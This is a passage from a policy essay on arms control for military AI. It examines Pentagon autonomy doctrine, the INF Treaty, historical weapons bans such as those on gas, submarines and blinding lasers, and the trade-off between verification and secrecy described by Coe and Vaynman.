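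Other changes suggest pressure towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and states that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true of current practice, since the doctrine concerns the future. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*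 describes a new buying process for the command that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

A national rule also needs people to apply it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were following a separate set of guidelines on responsible AI from 2021. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the findings weaken the case for relying on self-restraint. They also support that case in one respect,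 because the public learned of the failures from an American auditor, and no comparable body could publish such a report in Russia or China.

### Fail-safes, defences and secure nuclear forces

A state can also protect itself from accidents without a rival's consent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons without getting any promise in return. For the same reason, it could today share some methods for testing warning software.

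Defences that protect the forces that would retaliate can make a first strike less attractive. Shelters and jammers might have saved some of Russia's bombers in June 2025, and backup communications would help orders get through after an attack on a command post. A nationwide missile defence, by contrast, can make a first strike more attractive.

Péczeli suggests two commitments that would not restrict what states build. States could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems, and deter violations by threatening to respond in kind. They could also keep their satellites a minimum distance from a rival's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of missile launches. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed 700 kilometres, which would give a satellite's owner some time to react if another satellite approached.

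Keeping nuclear forces secure is harder to reconcile with the rest of this position. If the United States seeks a decisive advantage in AI, its armed forces will presumably want software that can find Chinese launchers and submarines. The better that software works, the less secure China's ability to retaliate becomes. A government that wants stability would have to refrain from threatening some of its rival's forces even when it could. Few supporters of a decisive advantage explain where they would set that limit.

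### Could national rules become a basis for agreement?

To some extent they already have. Péczeli describes the American-led Political Declaration of 2023 as a set of practices that the United States adopted on its own and hoped others would copy. The definition that the Geneva experts accepted in September also resembles the directive's, since both cover weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. A government risks little by making an international commitment to rules it already imposes on its own forces.

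But a government can change its national rules whenever it wants. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive now has its first fixed revision cycle, and argues that its definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that links sensors to weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A foreign government would be unwise to treat the directive as a fixed standard if American officials are still settling what its terms mean.

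China and Russia are unlikely to adopt an American directive. Each government could more realistically publish its own rules and explain who may grant exceptions. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. If the Pentagon also published the number of waivers each year, rivals could see whether exceptions were becoming normal, though they would have to trust the figure.

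### NATO's missiles and the treaty of 1987

The more ambitious claim is that military strength gets rivals to negotiate. Its supporters often cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides.

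Talks opened in November 1981. President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union refused to trade missiles it already had for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. In 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise with equal numbers of launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

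Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and talks resumed that month. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles also restrict American missile defence. He and Reagan signed the treaty in December. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

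Those who credit military strength for the deal point out that the Soviet Union rejected much the same terms in 1981 and accepted them in 1987, after NATO had shown that it would deploy new American missiles. One of these, the Pershing II, could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, so Soviet commanders had good reason to want it gone. Without the deployment, the United States would have had much less to offer.

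However, the deployment's first effect was to end the talks, and the missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev made his concession. By then the Soviet leadership had changed, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms and improve relations with the West. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, so he might also have given up the SS-20 in exchange for less.

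Western protesters may deserve some credit too. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that the "zero option", the idea of zero missiles on both sides, came from the European peace movement and the West German Social Democrats. Some American officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, the United States could hardly reject its own proposal.

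Both explanations can be true, since NATO's missiles gave it something to trade and Gorbachev was willing to make a deal. A single case cannot establish how much each contributed, but this one is evidence against the idea that strength is enough, because the same deployment led to a walkout under one Soviet leader and a treaty under another. The deployment also carried risks. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the danger was.

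NATO had also told the Soviet Union what it could do to stop the deployment. The United States does not seem to have made a similar offer about military AI, so its policy resembles only half of the 1979 decision. AI would also be harder to trade away than missiles, because inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile, but no country can prove that it has deleted every copy of a program.

Sceptics can also cite the treaty's later history. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. But the treaty had already eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and more than two decades had passed before the accusation.

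### Why leaders and laggards may both refuse

If competition gives one side a large lead, that side may no longer want limits. Daley (2026) suggests in *Proving the Negative* that the United States and China might agree to tell each other about large AI training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. A state that expected a lasting, decisive lead would have no reason to warn its rival. The state that is behind objects to a cap because it could make its inferiority permanent. China rejects talks on nuclear reductions partly for this reason.

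Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries are competing for a military advantage worth 100 points. A freeze today would give the leader 60 and the laggard 40. The leader expects to get 70 if the race continues, and the laggard expects to catch up and get 50. These expectations add up to 120, so at least one country is too optimistic, but each thinks it would gain 10 points by racing. If each counts the expense of the race and the risk of war as a combined loss of 5 points, both will refuse the freeze, but if each counts them as a loss of 15, both will accept it.

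Military strength can therefore make arms control more likely if the race reaches a stalemate and both governments lower their hopes, or if a frightening incident makes them take the risks more seriously. It makes agreement less likely, however, if the leading country comes to expect victory. If the United States achieved an "enduring" advantage, it would lose much of its reason to bargain. Some sceptics would be content with that, because a country that has won the race may not think it needs a treaty. But a losing rival with nuclear weapons could respond by putting them on higher alert or automating their use.

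The problem is much smaller for measures that do not freeze the balance of power, such as a hotline or a rule that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can agree to these while they compete. Caps on computing power or on the number of autonomous weapons would probably have to wait until both sides doubted they could win.

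## What past weapons limits show about when restraint holds

Rivals have agreed to limit weapons during arms races, and have sometimes held back from using them during wars. Both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons appeal to this record. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offers the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for a treaty. Sceptics cite the crossbow. A Church council forbade Christians to use it against each other in 1139, but it was common in European armies by the end of the century. These examples are useful only if we know why one ban held and the other failed.

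### Three lists of reasons

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked mainly at how a weapon's own characteristics affect whether restraint holds. He found that governments tend to resist limits on a weapon if it is effective, if many armies have already deployed it, if it threatens to upset the military or social order, or if field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. They accept limits more readily on a weapon the public has come to hate. Novelty has made some weapons easier to limit and others harder.

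Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined Watts's traits with her own into a list of twelve. Several of hers concern the rule or the politics around it. A ban has a better chance if it is clear and narrow, if other states can identify violations, if governments have regulated something similar before, and if armies have another way to do the same job. Scharre and Lamberth sorted such factors under desirability and feasibility, and added two considerations, whether armed forces can obey the rule and how many states it needs to succeed.

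Military value comes first, or close to it, in all of these accounts. Watts's is the most useful for AI because he separates two kinds of value. A weapon may give its owner dominance, as the atomic bomb did in 1945, or access to an enemy previously out of reach. Flamethrowers reached soldiers inside bunkers, while aircraft and submarines reached cities and merchant fleets far behind the front. Watts found that states were especially reluctant to limit weapons that gave them new access.

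A weapon's value also depends on the enemies a country faces. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan's rulers let firearms fall almost out of use for about 250 years after 1603, although Japanese armies had earlier carried tens of thousands of them. During that period, the country faced no foreign threat and very little rebellion. Some historians think this account exaggerates how far guns disappeared. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, then let every man over 16 own one when he went to war with France.

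The lists disagree about whether a weapon's disruptiveness helps or hinders restraint. Watts thinks a disruptive weapon is especially likely to escape regulation, because the states that fear it cannot stop others from wanting it. Scharre and Lamberth count disruption as a reason for restraint, citing the treaties on missile defences and on nuclear weapons in space. Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider whom the weapon threatens. The crossbow threatened knights and helped everyone who fought them, so it had eager buyers. A nuclear weapon in orbit would have endangered both superpowers. An AI authorized to launch missiles is more like the orbital weapon because it also endangers its owner, while software that finds a rival's submarines is more like the crossbow.

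Crootof thinks a weapon is easier to ban when it resembles familiar ones, because governments then understand what they would be giving up. Scharre and Lamberth, by contrast, see an advantage in limiting a weapon before an army depends on it, but accept that its value is hard to judge at that stage.

### Poison gas

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody knew then how useful gas would be. By the spring of 1915, armies stuck in trenches were desperate to break the stalemate. Germany had already fired some 21,000 shells filled with irritants in two attacks, with no effect. On 22 April, at Ypres in Belgium, its troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 soldiers. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that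 the Hague rule covered only projectiles, but both sides were soon firing gas shells.

Gas was less useful in the First World War than armies had hoped. Soldiers with protective gear mostly survived it, the wind could blow it back, and it caused less than 1% of the war's deaths. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of poisonous gas in war, however an army delivered it. States could still make and store gas, and many declared that the Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy used it first. The line was very clear, since soldiers usually recognise a gas attack quickly, and only the few powers with large chemical industries had to hold back.

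In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and did not use it against one another in any significant way. Germany also had nerve agents, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason for this restraint was that armies had learned from experience that gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. Countries were less restrained towards people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas in China, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust.

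The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a ban on possession and a system of inspections. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Syria used gas on its own people before and after it joined.

### The bombing of cities

In the Second World War, governments that refrained from using gas against each other still burned down each other's cities. This contrast is probably the most informative in the history of weapons limits, because the war, the leaders and the hatred were the same in both cases.

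A 1907 rule banned the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. It was hard to apply to aircraft because a city with a few anti-aircraft guns was arguably defended, even if the guns could not protect anyone in it. Lawyers drafted more detailed rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. Meanwhile, air forces came to expect enormous benefits from bombing. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, apparently without any evidence.

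Britain and Germany at first tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians. Lamberth and Scharre trace the collapse of this restraint to a mistake in August 1940, when German crews who had flown off course bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. The mistake was probably less decisive than they suggest, because Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and Britain had been attacking industrial targets in German towns since May.

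Crews flying at night could hardly keep to a rule that depended on what their bombs hit. A British study in 1941 found that, of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. Londoners could see that bombs had fallen, but not whether the crew had meant to drop them there. The rule failed even though only a handful of air powers had to cooperate and everyone could see the damage. Crews could break it by accident, and it forbade something leaders thought might win the war.

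### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a captain who wanted to sink an enemy merchant ship first had to get its crew to safety. A submarine therefore had to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War. But a submarine survives by hiding, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink one that had surfaced. Britain armed many of its merchant ships and disguised some warships as easy targets, which gave German captains good reason to attack without surfacing.

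Submarines were also extremely valuable. Britain imported most of its food, and in April 1917, two months after Germany had dropped all restrictions, submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Germany had held back in 1916 largely because it feared that the United States would enter the war, but its leaders later decided that the risk was worth taking.

Britain had the most to lose from submarines and tried to abolish them at conferences after the First World War. France and other countries with weaker navies would not give up a cheap weapon against a dominant fleet. Governments instead restated, in 1930 and 1936, the old rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them. The rule was clear, and survivors could report whether a captain had given a warning, but it required captains to sacrifice the surprise that made submarines worth having.

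Germany dropped the rule early in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to sink Japanese ships without warning. At Nuremberg, the judges declined to base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Allies had fought in the same way.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Limits on valuable weapons have sometimes worked for a while. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

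Battleships were the main measure of naval strength, so these governments gave up something they wanted, because a race would have been ruinously expensive and might have left none of them safer. Britain was deep in debt, Japan was spending roughly a third of its budget on the navy, and the US Congress did not want to pay for the American programme. The treaty had no inspections, but Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states may have assumed they could watch each other's ships being built. A battleship took years to build, and only five countries had to agree.

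Competition shifted to cruisers because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A 1930 treaty extended the caps to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits on fleet size ended two years later. Japan had accepted the lower ratio while its leaders thought an arms race would be worse, and it left when they came to prefer a race.

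### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers to disable sights and sensors, and similar beams could destroy a soldier's eyes. The 1995 protocol prohibits the use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It sets no limit on a laser's power and allows blinding as a side effect. According to Watts, the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development at the time, though they seem to have been meant mainly for use against optical equipment.

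Crootof argues that the ban on blinding lasers lasted because it required armies to give up so little. They could still use lasers to aim and even to kill. They could also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq. Manufacturers were already advertising blinding lasers in 1995, so the ban needed fairly wide support, but no army relied on them. No inspectors check compliance, though military doctors would notice a wave of soldiers with burnt retinas. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had ever used a blinding laser in armed conflict, and there seems to be no confirmed case since.

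Crootof rejects lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons because the latter are already in service, can do things no other weapon can, and are much harder to define. By her account, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than lasers, but concluded that this made an early ban more urgent. Urgency does not make a ban achievable, though, and Crootof has the better argument about whether one is. Campaigners can still learn from the laser ban to look for a rule that leaves armies a tolerable substitute.

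### Total bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans hold better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The bans on gas and lasers fit this pattern, as do the failed limits on bombers and submarines. Any use of gas is an obvious violation of a complete ban, but when a rule allows some bombing, each side can stretch the permitted category a little further than the other did.

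However, these cases do not show how much the form of the rule mattered, because the weapons also differed in value. Gas and blinding lasers were less useful than bombers and submarines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on military aircraft or submarines might have worked where rules on use failed. Britain's attempt to abolish submarines is a reason to doubt this, since other governments would not accept a ban and its durability was never tested. The crossbow is also a counterexample, because armies ignored the Church's ban even though it made no exceptions among Christians.

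Some partial rules have lasted. Police forces commonly use expanding bullets, which flatten on impact and make larger wounds, but an 1899 declaration bans them in war and most armies still follow it. This rule is easier to apply than a limit on bombing near houses, because a soldier has little trouble telling a war from a police patrol, while a bomber crew at night could not so easily tell whether a railway yard was far enough from the houses.

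### Purpose and technical detail

The 1899 gas rule restricted only certain ways of delivering gas, and Germany got around it at Ypres by using another. The laser rule covers weapons designed for a prohibited purpose, whatever their wavelength. In an older example from Scharre and Lamberth, European governments banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in 1868. Armies now routinely fire small explosive rounds at equipment, which violates the ban's wording, but they have mostly kept to its purpose by not making bullets that explode inside a person.

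Detailed technical limits can restrain weapons programs. The naval treaty consisted largely of technical detail and still restrained battleship building. The range limits in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty held for more than two decades before the United States accused Russia of breaking them. Numerical limits suit weapons that already exist and that other states can measure. When a weapon is still under development, it is safer to define the limit by the weapon's purpose, because nobody knows yet which numbers will matter.

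But a government can lie more easily about purpose than about tonnage. An air force that had burned down a city could say it had been aiming at the railway. A ban on drones "designed to target people" would have the same weakness, since their owner could say the cameras and software were for finding vehicles.

### Reprisal and law

Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which the political scientist James Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The history of gas warfare mostly fits this pattern. Italy had joined the 1925 Protocol, but in 1935 it used mustard gas in Ethiopia against an army that had none.

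Fear of reprisal did not protect cities from bombing in the Second World War. After bombs fell on London and Berlin, the British and German governments each used the other's raids to justify their own. A threat to retaliate in kind works best when both sides can tell a deliberate violation from an accident.

Governments sometimes hold back from using a weapon even when they have little reason to fear retaliation. American forces did not use gas in the costly battles for Iwo Jima and Okinawa in 1945, although Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas by then. The United States did not ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas, until 1975, but President Roosevelt had condemned gas in 1943 and promised not to use it first. Law can also matter, and Lamberth and Scharre note that democratic institutions can make a government more likely to keep complying with a treaty after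 its opponent has stopped.

Retaliating in kind would be a particularly bad safeguard for nuclear uses of AI, because a rival that automated its own launches in response would add to the danger. Limits on these uses have to rely more on each state's fear of what its own automated systems might do.

### Limits without inspectors

The naval treaty, the 1925 Protocol and the laser ban all restrained states for a time without inspectors. The clearest counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while building a huge secret weapons programme that lasted into the 1990s. That work took place in closed laboratories, where it was harder for other states to see than a battleship in a dockyard or the victims of a gas attack.

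According to an article in Communications of the ACM, autonomous weapons differ in kind from the weapons that states have banned without inspection, and a forbidden operating mode would be hard to detect. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, contrasts the strong institutions behind the Chemical Weapons Convention with the weakly enforced rule on expanding bullets, which she considers fragile. She may underestimate the bullet rule, given how long most armies have kept it. Inspection also has limits, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after inspectors oversaw the destruction of its declared stockpile.

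### How far to trust the record

There are too few past cases to test a list of twelve factors reliably. The factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways, but there have been only a few dozen serious attempts to limit a weapon, and many of them are related. For example, the 1925 Protocol grew out of the 1899 declaration, and both drew on a taboo against poison that is thousands of years old. Someone with a different hunch could fit a different list to the same events. Watts himself says that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon.

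The analysts also decide what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth include agreements that restrained states only for a period, so they count the naval treaty as a success. Anyone who wanted a limit to last until the next war would count it as a failure. The rule against gas would have looked like a failure in 1916 and a success in 1945. Crootof calls the laser ban by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. That is fair as a description of compliance, but the ban may have prevented very little if no army badly wanted the lasers.

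Weapons of little value are also overrepresented among the successes, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge. Suppose governments try to ban 40 weapons of little value and succeed with 30, then try to ban ten valuable ones and succeed with three. The weapons of little value make up 30 of the 33 successes, or 91 per cent. Someone who looked only at the successes might conclude that valuable weapons are almost impossible to ban, even though three of the ten attempts to ban them succeeded.

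Judgements of a weapon's value can also be circular if they are based on whether armies kept using it. Gas looked like a possible war-winner in early 1915, and the fact that armies later gave it up doesn't show that it is useless. It still has some value because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight.

### When a ban becomes achievable

The comparison between gas and city bombing, and the failure of the submarine rule, are better evidence than any count of successes because they show how restraint broke down. They suggest that a ban on an AI-enabled system is achievable when most of these conditions hold:

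- Each necessary state would prefer that nobody had the system than that everybody did, usually because it has a substitute or because the system also endangers its owner.
- Armed forces can obey the rule at the worst moment of a war without accepting defeat, and are unlikely to break it by accident.
- An officer can tell on the spot what the rule forbids. If the technology is still changing, the rule names a function and not a technical threshold.
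- Few states have to join, and none of them expects to win by leaving.
- Armed forces do not yet depend on the system.

States would also need a way to detect serious violations. Some of these conditions matter more than others. A weapon's high military value and the difficulty of obeying a rule seem enough to defeat the rule on their own, as they did with submarines. Complexity seems to be less of an obstacle, since the five naval powers managed with complicated rules.

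| Possible ban | What states would give up | How clear the line is | Could forces obey in a war? | States needed | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority over nuclear use | Little, unless a state fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Clear if a person must decide after the alarm | Yes, and most leaders would want to | Nine have nuclear weapons, and three could remove most of the danger | Good |
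| Uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles | Little for most states, but Russia would lose Poseidon | Clear once the text excludes missiles | Yes, easily | The same nine, with Russia indispensable | Fair, if Russia gets something in return |
| Autonomous anti-personnel drones | A lot, and probably more each year | Fairly clear for drones that pick out people, less so for attacks on occupied vehicles | With difficulty, when jamming cuts the pilot's link | Dozens, and armed groups could build them too | Poor for a universal ban, better for a narrow one among willing states |
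| AI surveillance of nuclear forces | A great deal, including ordinary intelligence and warning | Very unclear, because the same software can track lorries and launchers | Hardly, since sensors record whatever is there | Few at first, but more as satellites and software spread | Very poor |

The nuclear launch rule has no close precedent, because past bans covered weapons and their uses rather than who makes a decision. It most resembles the laser ban, because most states would be giving up something they do not need. It could therefore succeed without changing much at first. The rule on uncrewed vehicles is more like the naval treaty, because it covers large military craft that few countries own, and a state that thinks the bargain is unfair may leave.

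In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to autonomous weapons in general and thought it unlikely that many states would soon ratify specific rules, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed some of that uncertainty, mostly in ways that make a ban harder.

If jamming cuts a drone's link and the rule requires a person to choose the target, the pilot may have to give up the attack. A submarine captain in 1915 faced a somewhat similar choice, but losing a cheap aircraft is a much smaller sacrifice than the crew he might have lost by obeying the rules. Software that only follows the pilot's chosen target could also serve as a substitute for full autonomy, as dazzlers did for blinding lasers under the laser ban. A ban on drones that choose people for themselves is therefore harder than the laser ban but not hopeless,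 at least until armies come to depend on them.

Software that finds hidden missile launchers provides the kind of access that Watts found states least willing to give up. A government could promise not to use it to find a rival's launchers, but the same images may give warning of an attack, and its commanders would want to see them in a crisis. A phrase such as "no destabilising surveillance" would be as hard to apply as "undefended" was in 1940. Governments that fear this software would probably do better to protect their launchers, or to negotiate limits on the missiles that could destroy them, because a treaty can cap missiles by number and range.

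## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A treaty can cap the number and range of missiles only if each side can count the other's missiles, but the information needed to count them may also be enough for a rival to hit them. Most ideas for checking software, hardware or chips raise a similar problem, because the inspected state has to give outsiders access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control.

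### Why fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation

The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016. When two rivals both build up their forces, the balance between them often stays much the same, so they could have saved the money by agreeing to keep that balance. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret.

Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because an honest state could prove its compliance by opening its bases. Neither side would need to trust the other if inspectors could go anywhere at any time, because they would notice cheating at once and the cheater's rival could respond just as it would have without a treaty.

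States refuse to accept inspections this intrusive because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. The inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned, because it may do better by attacking, or by building weapons to counter what it saw, than by keeping the agreement.

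The formal model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as an attack or an arms build-up. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If it accepts, it then decides whether to pay for a secret weapons programme, which may fail. The monitoring state receives a signal that sometimes misses a programme but never gives a false alarm. Openness makes misses rarer but can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

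Coe and Vaynman derive three results:

- If a state's own intelligence would detect cheating reliably enough, the rivals can agree without inspections.
- If it would not, they need inspections, and the amount of monitoring has to lie between a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor, the inspected state would cheat. Above the ceiling, the inspecting state would exploit what it saw.
- If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling, and the rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

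The last result depends on the model's assumption that both states know how valuable the weapon is and how quickly the other could build it, which does not hold for AI. Frequent false alarms would also make deals harder, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

An agreement needs more monitoring when a state can arm quickly or when a small violation matters a lot. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance less. A state can accept less monitoring when it keeps other secrets near the things inspectors need to see.

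### A simplified example

The following sum uses invented numbers and is far simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model. Let *m* be the amount of monitoring, from 0 to 1, and suppose that it is also the chance of catching a cheat. A cheat who escapes detection gains *G*, and one who is caught loses *P*. Cheating does not pay if

*m* × *P* > (1 − *m*) × *G*, which is the same as *m* > *G*/(*G* + *P*).

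The deal saves the inspected state *S* by ending the arms race, but monitoring exposes secrets at a cost of *c* × *m*. The deal is worth keeping if

*S* > *c* × *m*, which is the same as *m* < *S*/*c*.

Suppose *G* is 6, *P* is 4, *S* is 5 and *c* is 10. Monitoring has to be above 0.6 to deter cheating and below 0.5 to be worth accepting, so no deal is possible. If engineers halve *c* to 5, any level of monitoring between 0.6 and 1 meets both conditions. At *m* = 0.7, an honest state loses 3.5 through exposure and saves 5, while a cheat can expect to lose 1.

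Other policies can open a range too. Each row of the table changes one of the original numbers and leaves the rest alone.

| Quantity | Policy that moves it | Change | Range in which a deal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*, the gain from cheating | Protect one's own forces, so that a rival's secret weapons achieve less | 6 to 3 | 0.43 to 0.5 |
| *P*, the cost of being caught | Agree on penalties in advance and stay ready to respond | 4 to 9 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
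| *S*, the saving from a deal | Study accidents jointly, so that leaders see more danger in an arms race | 5 to 7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| *c*, the cost of exposure | Use instruments that report only compliance, and keep other secrets away from inspected sites | 10 to 5 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Monitoring that needs no consent | Improve satellites, and promise not to hide treaty-limited weapons from them | 0 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

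The last row differs from the others because satellites would provide a monitoring level of 0.3 even without a treaty. Only monitoring beyond that level exposes anything new, so the ceiling is 0.3 + 5/10 = 0.8.

Protecting one's own forces looks especially useful because it can lower both *c* and *G*. An inspector who finds out where a missile launcher is based learns much less if the launcher is usually somewhere else. Heavier penalties are riskier because they would make a false alarm more harmful. Nobody can reliably quantify the value of a secret, so the calculation is useful only for considering which quantity stands in the way of a particular agreement.

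### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not provide that proof, and only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and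 his officials worry that granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

The Iraq case shows that a state with no forbidden weapons can have a strong reason to turn inspectors away. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is too confident, because the US government was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found another reason to continue.

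Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections might have solved this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought it had worked.

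France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers worried more that France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany than about what an enemy would do with the information. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

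The CIA reported in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more about American ones. The best evidence of this trade-off comes from the two rounds of talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and sensitive factories.

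In the second round, the United States proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This left the Soviet Union some room to hide violations, but both governments judged it good enough. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

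This case is persuasive because the missiles stayed the same while the inspections changed. But the Soviet leader changed too, and a government that wants an agreement may well decide that inspections are less dangerous than it used to think. We can't tell from the history how much of the new attitude was due to the sensor and how much to Gorbachev.

The arms races in the three cases are important because they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But there are only three cases, and Coe and Vaynman chose them.

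### What 24 technologies show

Some weapons are much easier than others to inspect without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why in *Dual Use Deception*, which examines 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms. Five of these changed character over time, which brought the number of cases to 29.

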